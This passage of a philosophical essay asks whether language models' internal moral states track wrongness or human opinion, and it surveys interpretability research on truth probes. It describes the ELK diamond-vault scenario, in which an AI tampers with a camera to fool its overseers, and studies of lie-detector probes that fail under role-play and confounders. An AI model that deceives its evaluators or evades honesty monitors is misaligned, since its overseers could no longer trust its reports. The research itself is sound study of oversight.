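Philosophers first met this problem in thinking about minds. A simple theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it, so a brain state that dogs cause represents dogs. Landau and Keren describe two difficulties that Jerry Fodor raised. First, the causal path from the dog to the brain also includes the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, and the theory gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog instead of these. Second, a horse in poor light may also cause the state. We want to call that a mistake, but on the simple theory the state represents dog-or-horse-in-poor-light, so it is correct. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives another example, in which blows to the head also cause the state and its content becomes dog-or-blow-to-the-head.

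W has the same problem. Suppose it is high for theft and also for wearing a hat in church, because many writers in the corpus condemned both. If W represents wrongness, it is presumably mistaken about the hat, but if it represents being judged wrong, it is correct. The correlations are the same in either case, so they can't settle which one W represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks the general version of this question about networks, such as what makes a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things.

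Better measurement would not settle what an internal state is about. *Use and usability* (2026) compares someone with normal vision to someone wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image. Each person's internal state carries the same amount of information about the scene, so correlation alone does not show that the person in the glasses misperceives it. Similarly, W would carry exactly as much information about condemnation if it were instead high for accepted acts and low for condemned ones.

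Landau and Keren suggest that the disjunction problem has a practical counterpart in Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models offer more chances for accidental similarity. These seem to be separate problems. Null calibration can remove similarity that is due to chance, but W's link to condemnation is not due to chance, and any link it has to wrongness may not be either.

### Slavery as a test of error

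Any representation can be mistaken, so one way to work out what W represents is to ask when it would be mistaken. Suppose a model processes a letter in which a planter in colonial Virginia describes buying a family, and W reads "acceptable". The planter's community accepted such purchases, so the reading is correct if W represents the community's judgment. It is mistaken if W represents wrongness and slavery was wrong.

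A reading of "wrong" for slavery would not show that the internal state W tracked moral facts. Nearly every community today condemns slavery, so W might represent their judgment instead of the planters'. We therefore need a theory of content to determine which readings in the test count as mistakes.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases a state's content on its causal role in a computation, and requires that the state be able to misrepresent. In one of its examples, a variable represents whether two shapes are the same. Suppose a network matches a simple causal model of this task on every input except one. We could say that the network represents sameness and gets one case wrong, or we could write a second causal model with that exception built into its variable, so that the network makes no mistakes. Similarly, we could say that W represents wrongness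 but is mistaken about slavery, or that it represents what the writer's community judges wrong. The second description fits better, but if we always chose the description that fits better, no state could ever misrepresent anything.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests a stricter standard, on which a failure is an error only if it counts as one within the system's own organisation, and not just to an observer. Suppose W reads "wrong" and leads the model to predict that the planter will express remorse. The next sentence contradicts the prediction, and if this happens during training, the weights change. If W reads "acceptable", neither happens. By this standard the "acceptable" reading is correct, and only observers who condemn slavery would call it a mistake.

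Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, supports the same conclusion. Horses in poor light cause the "dog" state only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if horses never did, so the state represents dogs. The same test applies to W. If people stopped condemning an act that really is wrong, W would presumably go low. If the act stopped being wrong but people kept condemning it, W would stay high. W's link to wrongness therefore depends on its link to judgment, but not the reverse, so W represents judgment.

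A rival family of theories, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies to language models, holds that a set of states represents a domain at least partly by mirroring its relations, as distances on a map mirror distances between towns. A model might place insults, theft and murder in an order that mirrors how bad people think these acts are. If people are roughly right, the order also mirrors how bad the acts really are, so the theory doesn't settle which one the model represents. On slavery, the model's states would fit the planters' ordering better than the true one. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the long-standing objection that such mappings are trivially easy to find, so a correspondence can give a state content only if it is backed by the right causes or history.

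### What training selects the state for

Teleosemantic theories, developed by Ruth Millikan and others, supply that history by holding that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that defenders usually take a thing's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of toads' perceptual states, which persisted because toads that had them caught more flies. If a toad snaps at a pebble, its perceptual state has failed to perform its function and so has misrepresented the pebble. This gives teleosemantic theories an account of error that simple causal theories lack.

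The usual objection to the classical theory is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory none of his states represents anything. Landau and Keren recommend Nicholas Shea's response. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but thinks they can acquire it as he interacts with the world, gets feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour. If learning can supply functions, a neural network's states can represent things without an evolutionary history.

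*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) notes Fodor's objection that functions also leave content undetermined. If nearly every small dark moving thing in a toad's pond is a fly, selection for catching flies is also selection for catching small dark moving things. Likewise, training on cases where wrongness and judgments of wrongness coincide cannot favour W tracking one over the other. Only cases where they differ can do so, and only if the model's reward depends on which one it follows.

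Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, contains many such cases. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* suggests that the function of a set of weights depends on how they help reduce the loss. If 95 of 100 planters' letters approve of slavery, a model that uses moral status to predict the writers' verdicts, and so gives condemnation a probability of 95%, has an average loss of 2.85 nats, while a model that gives approval a probability of 95% has a loss of 0.20. Training therefore pushes whatever drives these predictions toward the planters' judgments. If Railton is right that injustice helps to predict later reform, training might also preserve a state other than W because it carries information about injustice. On a teleosemantic theory that state would be about injustice, but W would still be about what people judge.

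W might not even be about being judged wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Success at the proximate function is judged entirely within language, so W might represent only that words of condemnation are likely to follow. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees that it is hard to find a function in pretraining that involves the world.

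In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. A network that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the position, because the position determines which moves are legal. In moral text, the equivalent of the position seems to be the writer's judgment, since that determines whether the next sentence condemns an act. W would then be about people's attitudes, which are outside language, but not about wrongness. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that models' contents match no human concept. W might represent something like "acts that start arguments", which includes theft, wearing a hat in church and many political acts.

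*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) separates what a state represents from the standard it has to meet. A belief is defective if it is false. But if I imagine that I am the head chef at a French restaurant, what I imagine is false without being defective. The paper argues that a pretrained model's internal states are like this, since they only have to help predict the data, and a false but simpler world model could do that better than a true one. So W might represent wrongness, falsely represent slavery as acceptable, and still not be defective.

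### Earning the approval of raters

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare the model's outputs by criteria such as honesty and harmlessness. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives a model functions that involve the world. If training rewards factually correct answers, the states that help to produce them have the function of fitting the facts, and a state that leads to a false answer has misrepresented something. A state can have this function even if the model is inaccurate, just as prey animals' alarm states have the function of indicating predators even though the animals often react to predators that aren't there.

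Hofweber and colleagues accept that training of this kind may give a model beliefs, but they note the objection that the feedback follows what the raters believe rather than what is true. This may not matter much for factual questions. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward a false answer, but anyone can look up the capital, and other raters will usually get it right. Raters who share a moral mistake have no similar way to check it. If planters had done the rating, they would have rewarded the model for treating slavery as acceptable, and training would have kept W because it matched their views.

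A realist might answer that developers ask raters to favour outputs that are harmless, not outputs the raters believe to be harmless. Whether that helps depends on what gives an artefact its function. If the designer's purpose does, then W is supposed to track wrongness and its reading on slavery is an error, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high is in error because it was built to measure temperature. If the function comes from what training actually selected for, then W is supposed to track the raters' approval, and its reading is correct. Teleosemantic theories of minds mostly rely on actual selection, which favours the second view.

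But this argument may prove too much, because children also learn the word "wrong" largely through other people's approval and disapproval. If that could teach them to represent only what their parents disapprove of, a planter's daughter who concluded that her parents were wrong to own slaves would be contradicting herself, and she isn't. So either approval and disapproval can teach a concept of wrongness, or something else about children contributes to the content of their moral thoughts.

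An internal state may be about wrongness, rather than about being judged wrong, because of how it is used. The daughter's thought that slavery is wrong can lead her to refuse an inheritance or help someone escape. In a pretrained model, W affects only the prediction of what some writer will say next. This difference matters on Shea's theory, which holds that a state's content depends partly on what the rest of the system does with it. If later training makes the model refuse requests when W is high, W's role becomes somewhat closer to that of the daughter's concept of wrongness. But the model would still have learned which acts score high on W from text and raters, so the training may change what kind of state W is without correcting any of its scores.

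### Training that would aim a state at moral facts

W has the function of tracking moral facts only if training preserved it because it carried information about those facts. So at least some of the training feedback would have to match the facts where they differ from people's judgments. How this could happen depends on what moral facts are.

Suppose a naturalist is right that wrongness consists in causing needless suffering. Developers could show a model many workplace rules that everyone involved accepts, have it rate each one, and score the ratings against injury and illness records from the following ten years, without anyone's further opinions. Training would favor weights that detected harm nobody had yet condemned. The resulting state would have the function of tracking suffering, and so of tracking wrongness if the theory is correct. But the developers would have chosen the records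 by assuming the theory, and followers of Boyd would also collect data on friendship and political participation.

If moral facts cause nothing, no record of outcomes could supply the feedback. Hofweber and colleagues suggest another route to truth, training a model on text that developers have selected for being true. They stress that the selection has to be deliberate, because text that happens to be mostly true would not make truth part of what the model's states are for. Developers can select true sums by checking the calculations. To do the same for ethics, they would have to recognise true moral claims, and any bias they shared would end up in the corpus. The moral facts would enter the process only as what the developers were aiming at.

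For theories that tie moral truth to idealised judgment, a partial version seems feasible. Developers could ask the headmaster who canes boys for lying to rate an output, show him the records that caning doesn't work, and train the model only on the rating he gives afterwards. With enough raters and topics, W would acquire the function of tracking what people judge once they know more. Those judgments would probably still fall far short of the ones Firth's ideal observer would make.

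### Whether a model borrows the reference of "wrong"

A model's words could be about wrongness even if W is not. Most people couldn't identify a sample of uranium, but their word "uranium" refers to it because they learned the word from others, in a chain that leads back to people who had worked with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models are one more link in such chains. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's theory of names to make a similar case, but only for proper names and what Koch calls paradigm terms. Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. A network may have no intentions, but training might serve the same purpose, since it penalises a model for using words differently from the people who wrote the text.

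If "wrong" can pass down such a chain, the slavery test gives a split result. W reads "acceptable", which correctly matches the planters' judgment. But if a user asks whether the purchase was wrong and W leads the model to answer "no", the answer is false, because the word has kept its human meaning.

Borrowed reference of this kind gives little protection against error. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses Izzy, whom Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine spending his whole life in a sensory-deprivation chamber, with a text screen as his only contact with the world. Izzy's words can refer to things outside, but he cannot perceive, measure or change any of them. A system that depends on other people's text relies on what they perceived, and nothing in the exchange corrects the system if they were mistaken. A model could therefore refer to wrongness in every moral sentence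 it produces without ever being corrected by wrongness itself.

All of this assumes that "wrong" refers to something when people use it. On Boyd's causal theory of reference, a term refers to a property if causal links between the property and people's use of the term tend, over time, to make what they say approximately true of it. People once held many false beliefs about water, but contact with water gradually corrected them. Boyd thinks the cluster of human goods regulates our use of "good" in a similar way. If so, a model that learned "good" from us uses it to refer to that cluster, even if no single internal state encodes the whole cluster.

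Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons challenged Boyd's theory in the early 1990s with the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet like ours where the liquid in the lakes has a different chemical make-up. Putnam concluded that the inhabitants' word "water" refers to that liquid, so they are not contradicting us when they say that water isn't H2O. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to guide and criticise conduct, as we do, but a different property causally regulates their use of the words. Suppose that our use follows the consequences of acts and theirs follows a set of strict duties. We say that it is right to lie to save a friend, and they say that it is wrong. On Boyd's theory, our word "right" and theirs refer to different properties, so we are not contradicting each other. Horgan and Timmons think we would obviously be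 disagreeing. If they are right, causal regulation does not settle what moral words refer to.

A defender of Boyd can say that we and they disagree about what to do, which doesn't require our sentences to contradict each other. Imagine a model trained on the writing of both planets. It would learn that verdicts on lying vary by planet, much as verdicts on slavery vary by century, and it would model g very well for both. On Boyd's theory, its word "wrong" would refer to different things depending on which planet's style it was writing in, as "football" does in Britain and the United States. On Horgan and Timmons's view, the word would keep one meaning throughout. The weights would be the same in either case, so inspecting the model couldn't tell us which view is right.

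### Wrongness as a magnet

Some realists reply to Moral Twin Earth with David Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what our words refer to. Nelson Goodman's "grue" example, which Ramidi and Scharp use to question whether shared structure reveals anything fundamental, illustrates the idea. Something is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, so our use of "green" so far fits both properties. On Lewis's view, the word refers to greenness because greenness is more natural. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied this idea, known as reference magnetism, to moral words. If wrongness is an especially natural property, it can attract the reference of "wrong" on both planets even though neither planet's use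 of the word fits it exactly. The two planets would then be talking about the same property, and at least one of them would be mistaken about lying.

The same principle might fix the content of W. Suppose W matches the judgments of the writer's community in 97% of cases and the moral facts in 80%. Under magnetism, W could still be about wrongness, despite the worse fit, if wrongness is a natural enough property. W would then be mistaken about slavery. This would let the realist avoid the other theories' conclusion, but nobody has said how much more natural wrongness must be to outweigh a 17-point difference in fit.

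It is also unclear that wrongness is the more natural candidate. Ramidi and Scharp observe that naturalist theories tend to treat everything normative as derivative rather than fundamental. Van Roojen's version avoids this problem by making naturalness relative to a field of inquiry, so that moral terms can refer to a property because it matters in ethics, even if it doesn't matter in physics. But being judged wrong is a natural property in psychology and sociology, and a system that predicts what people write seems closer to those fields than to ethics. So magnetism is more promising as an account of what moral words refer to than of what W represents. People use "wrong" in moral inquiry, and if that is enough to make the word refer to wrongness, a model can use the word with the same reference.

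What the model borrows then depends on which account of human moral language is right. If Mackie is right, it borrows a word for a property that nothing has. If Harman's relativism is right, its moral sentences are incomplete until the context supplies a group. If expressivists are right, "wrong" is not mainly used to refer, so there may be little reference to borrow.

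## Separating truth from opinion inside models where the truth is known

We cannot check whether a model's internal state tracks wrongness without first deciding which acts are wrong. Facts about cities, sums and planets are easier to check, so researchers have used them to study whether a model encodes what is true separately from what someone believes. They have had some success, but several methods that seemed to find truth had found something correlated with it instead.

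### A stolen diamond and two ways to answer

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what a camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system carries out the actions that lead to them. Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after a thief has taken it.

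To predict that video accurately, the predictor has to encode the tampering somehow, since the tampering is why the camera will show a diamond. The authors call such information latent knowledge. The obvious way to extract it is to train a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't follow.

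Two different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor encodes what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

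In the simple cases people draw the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the video is misleading, and people can't label those cases reliably. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse because training would then favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 simple videos, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 9,950. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem remains even when every label is correct.

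The direct translator is like the moral function f, and the human simulator is like the judgment function g. If we trained a reporter on people's answers to "Was this wrong?", we would not know whether it had learned f or g. Whether the diamond is in the vault is not a philosophically difficult question, and predicting the video requires the answer. The moral case is harder because philosophers disagree about whether either is true of questions about wrongness.

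### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest using a model of people's mistaken beliefs to interpret their feedback. Their example is an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Ordinary training would treat that feedback as approval of hovering in front of the ball. If we knew what the evaluators believed, we could treat it as approval of grasping instead.

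In their framework, an evaluator values a piece of behaviour by adding up its features, weighted by how much they like each one:

G = λ · R

G_O = ε · R

Here R lists how much the evaluator values each feature, λ lists how strongly each feature was actually present, and ε lists how strongly the evaluator believed it was present. We want to know G, the value of what happened, but the evaluator's feedback gives us G_O, the value of what they thought happened. If we know ε, we can work out R from the feedback and then apply R to λ to get G.

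This doesn't always give a unique answer. If the evaluators mistake every hovering hand for a grasping one, we can't learn from their feedback how much they value hovering. Lang and Forré prove that the answer is unique if the evaluators' beliefs, across all their observations, linearly cover the combinations of features that can occur. In this example, one clear view of a hovering hand would be enough.

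The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Lang and Forré suggest that, in practice, a large model could supply ε, perhaps after a prompt to think like a typical evaluator. But they note that while such models can simulate people in their outputs, it is unclear whether the models' internal representations also change.

The method also takes the evaluator's values as given and corrects only mistaken beliefs about what happened. The headmaster who approves of caning because he thinks it makes boys honest would get credit for valuing honesty. If he instead approves because he thinks liars deserve to suffer, the method would recover that principle accurately, whether or not it is right.

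### Looking for truth through consistency

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) tries to avoid human labels altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the idea that truth has a logical structure that few other features share. If a statement is true, its negation is false. Their method looks for a direction in a model's activations that behaves this way:

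1. Take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻).

2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

3. Train a linear probe p, which turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

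   L = [ p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)) ]² + min{ p(x⁺), p(x⁻) }²

The first term is low when the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second term is low when at least one of them is close to 0, so it penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5. If the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives both 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

Across ten datasets, the probes answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after calibration. These averages cover five models and omit a sixth, which had already trained on most of the test datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%.

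Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations still carried the right answers when the outputs did not. However, the misleading text had little effect on most of the other models' outputs, so this evidence comes mainly from one model.

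The loss also doesn't specify which of the probe's two answers means "yes". For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose without labels, at least in principle.

### Why consistency is not enough

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach the lowest possible loss by sorting questions into any two groups, such as those that contain the letter "q" and those that don't. It could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for questions with a "q", and do the reverse for the rest. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so both terms of the loss would be zero. A second theorem extends the result to imperfect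 probes by showing that for any probe, there is another with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions in any way we choose.

These theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could express them or that training would find them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations, and truth might be one of them. But the consistency condition gives no reason to expect truth to be prominent, and it wouldn't help separate f from g, because a community's opinions are usually consistent in the same way. For example, planters who thought buying a family was acceptable also rejected the statement that it was not.

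The paper then tests these methods in practice, first on film reviews that the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. The researchers added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

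In the second experiment, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected at first but showed a similar pattern when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

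The third experiment did not state Alice's opinion about the text being classified. In the examples, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she gave the wrong topic for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting values, almost half gave Alice's wrong answer instead of the real topic on new texts about companies. They still did well on the other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL did not show the effect at all.

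These probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the second experiment, a probe could get the same results by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. But they expect the problem to persist in better methods. Anyone's beliefs can be consistent, and features that represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict text from the internet. If models have such features, a search for consistent beliefs might find many sets of them, with no way to tell which set is the model's own.

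A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments. The activations therefore contained the right answers, and the difficulty was finding the direction that represented them.

### Speakers who do arithmetic

A model that only has to predict what each speaker will say could learn every speaker's opinions separately, without encoding which of them are true. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models learn about truth because truthful speakers resemble one another. News organisations and scientific bodies, for example, may share a formal style as well as many beliefs. The paper calls the features that truthful speakers share a truthful persona, and a model that learns to recognise this persona can predict what those speakers will say about new topics.

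To test this, the researchers created an artificial world of speakers who write equations. Each equation contains a speaker's name, two numbers, an operator and a result. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Using the same operator, one speaker might write that 3 and 2 make 5, and another that they make 1. Reliable speakers used the true meaning 80% to 100% of the time, and unreliable speakers 0% to 20% of the time.

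The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on two versions of this world, each with four speakers and between 8 and 20 operators. In the first, two speakers were reliable on every operator and two on none. In the second, each speaker was reliable on a different set of operators, and none was reliable on all of them. The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations just before the result to predict whether the model's answer would be true. They trained the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't just memorise which speakers were reliable on which operators.

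The probes scored higher in the first world for every number of operators, and their scores varied much more between runs in the second. Truth was easier to read from the activations when the reliable speakers formed a group.

Another experiment tested how the models would answer for a speaker on an operator they had never seen that speaker use. When the training data contained a reliable group, the models gave mostly true answers for a speaker who had been reliable on the other operators. Without such a group, they gave mostly false answers for the same speaker, because the most similar speaker in training had been unreliable on that operator.

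The models also seemed to compute both the true and the false answer. For the world with a reliable group, Joshi and colleagues trained a separate probe to read off each one, for four speakers on an operator those speakers never used in the models' training data.

| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy across the four speakers |
|---|---|
| The true result | 92% to 100% |
| A control result, for comparison | 45% to 48% |
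| The false result | 79% to 96% |
| A control result, for comparison | 24% to 25% |

Both results were readable whether or not the speaker was reliable, which suggests that the model computes both and then selects one based on who is speaking. A model of moral text could similarly encode both the planters' and the abolitionists' verdicts on the same purchase, and output the one that fits the writer.

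But in the first world, nothing in the data marks one group's answers as the true ones. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" on every operator, the two reliable speakers would become unreliable and the two unreliable ones reliable, but the equations would not change. The model could learn that there are two groups, but only the researchers' labels determine which group the probe calls truthful. Real facts may provide other clues, since true answers could be simpler to compute or agree better with what else the model has learned. Joshi and colleagues note that they made the two answers equally easy to compute, and leave open whether truth is simpler in real text.

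The same paper also reports some evidence from a larger model, Alpaca. A probe could predict from the question alone whether the model's answer would be truthful, though with an F1 score of only about 65% (F1 combines precision and recall). Training Alpaca on truthful answers to some questions raised the share of truthful answers on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training it on false answers lowered the share to 10%. Both results fit the idea of a truthful persona. However, the paper defines truthful text as text consistent with facts on which most domain experts agree, so its truthful persona depends partly on what experts think.

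### Historical people and what they believed

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Benjamin Sturgeon (not the philosopher who replied to Harman), Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. They used 15 personas, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin and five typical people of a particular era. For each persona, they wrote 120 statements that are false today but that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the model represents them can't be due to their truth value.

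Their truth probe was a linear classifier trained on 800 true and 800 false statements about simple facts. They scaled its output so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true statement scored 1. They then tried several ways of giving a model a persona:

- a prompt describing the character
- up to 32 examples of biographical questions and answers in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character
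- character training, which teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the character's outlook, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

For comparison, they also tested models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

The personas worked in the sense that the models stayed in character. With only a prompt, Llama 3.3 70B gave answers that fitted the persona's identity every time, and with fine-tuning it did so 98.4% of the time. But the truth probe hardly moved. The researchers also prefilled a false claim as the model's own statement, and then either challenged it or asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The main results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

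| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

We can't compare the last row directly with the others, because its shift was measured on different statements, which deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them. Its other two figures cover a wider range of topics. Neutral statements hardly moved in the misaligned models, and giving character training the same amount of data did not close the gap. The researchers think role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world. This is plausible, but some of the statements in the last row are partly moral, and a probe trained on simple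 facts may measure something different on them.

Role-play changed the probe's scores for false statements in general, but those the character would have believed still scored higher than those the character would have rejected. This happened for all 15 personas, with both prompting and fine-tuning. The model therefore seems to encode what the character would accept, and this somewhat affects the truth probe's scores.

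To test whether the model represented truth and the persona's beliefs in the same way, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate what the persona would have believed from what it would have rejected. The cosine between this probe's direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This is good evidence that the model does not use one direction for both. It is not evidence of any special relation between them, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

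The paper warns that the truth probe may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of truth. One of its results supports this concern. After persona fine-tuning, the false statements that the personas would have believed had an average score of 0.43, but the training had raised that average by only 0.05, so they must already have scored well above ordinary false statements. The aether claim, for example, sounds plausible and appears in many respectable old books, and the probe may be partly detecting those qualities.

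Another problem is that "true" here means what people accept today. A probe that tracked modern expert opinion would also have separated modern claims from the beliefs of Darwin's contemporaries. Physicists' experiments give us good reason to trust modern opinion about the aether, but the probe's score can't show whether it tracks the facts or the current consensus about them.

### Lie detectors tested on role-play

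Lie detectors for language models are probes meant to predict from a model's activations whether its output is honest. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts. The 15 characters included a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models, and each question has one answer from the ordinary assistant and one from the character.

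The models produced the false statements themselves, unlike in the historical-persona study. Sturgeon and colleagues presented the statements as if a user had written them, though they report that their results changed little when the statements were presented as the model's own words.

The researchers measured each probe with AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But in this test every false answer came with a prompt that set up the character, and every true answer came with the ordinary assistant's prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used.

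The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. One probe, based on asking the model whether it has just lied, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Another, trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest, fell from 0.862 to 0.438, so both were now worse than chance. Two others barely changed, including one trained on paired true and false replies to the same prompt.

To explain the failures, they built three tests in which truth went against something that usually accompanies it:

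- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, so that the false answer became the more likely one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt said that the character privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The model had to put its answer in square brackets. The wrong answer obeyed this instruction and the correct answer did not.

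Every earlier probe failed at least one test. On the compliance test, all but one scored below chance, some of them far below, so they tended to rank obedient wrong answers above disobedient right ones. The exception scored 0.956, but its direction was reversed on other tests, so this score was not a real success. Training often rewards models for being both honest and obedient, which may be why probes fail to separate the two.

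One of the eight methods trains a probe on the same kind of simple factual statements used in the historical-persona study. On the same model, it scored 0.982 on the likelihood test but only 0.621 on persona belief and 0.070 on compliance. Likelihood may therefore be a smaller problem for such probes than Sturgeon and colleagues feared in that study's caveat, and other confounders a larger one. However, the two probes are not identical, and small differences in training data and layer can affect the scores.

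von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts, and included cases in which the prompt told the model to give the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt, and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. They had designed its training data to remove these confounders, so the perfect scores are not surprising, but the improvement on the characters is more impressive. There are probably other confounders, because on another model, Gemma 4, the probe that asks about lying passed all three tests almost perfectly and still scored only 0.171 on the characters.

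Even the new probe could be tracking either the truth or what the assistant would say. The researchers defined a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. They then discarded every question that the assistant got wrong, so the truth and the assistant's answer always match in the remaining questions. This may not matter for detecting lies, but a probe that tracks what the assistant would say would repeat the assistant's mistakes.

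### Labels that do not depend on the opinions

Suppose a community is right about 95% of factual statements, and we test a probe on a random sample of them. A probe that tracked only the community's opinion would score 95% on truth, and we might well conclude that it had found truth. Now choose 400 statements, with 100 in each of these groups:

| | Community believes it | Community rejects it |
|---|---|---|
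| **True** | 100 | 100 |
| **False** | 100 | 100 |

The opinion probe now scores 50% on truth, while a probe that tracked truth would score 100%. The successful experiments all separated truth from opinion in roughly this way. Farquhar and colleagues chose Alice's opinion at random, Sturgeon and colleagues varied what the persona believed among statements that were all false, and von Klinski and colleagues put true and false answers after the same prompt.

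To fill in the table, we need to know which statements are true without asking the community. In the factual cases, we can use a map, a calculation or a telescope. The Ptolemaic astronomer's opinion about the Earth doesn't affect the label, because astronomers established the Earth's motion by observation. The method separates truth only from the opinions we have varied, so a probe that distinguishes truth from the astronomer's opinion might still follow an error that everyone shares today.

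For moral claims, we would have to fill in the table using our own moral judgment, which is also part of g. So a probe that scored 100% on slavery might only have separated the planters' opinion from ours.

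## What studies of moral representations have measured

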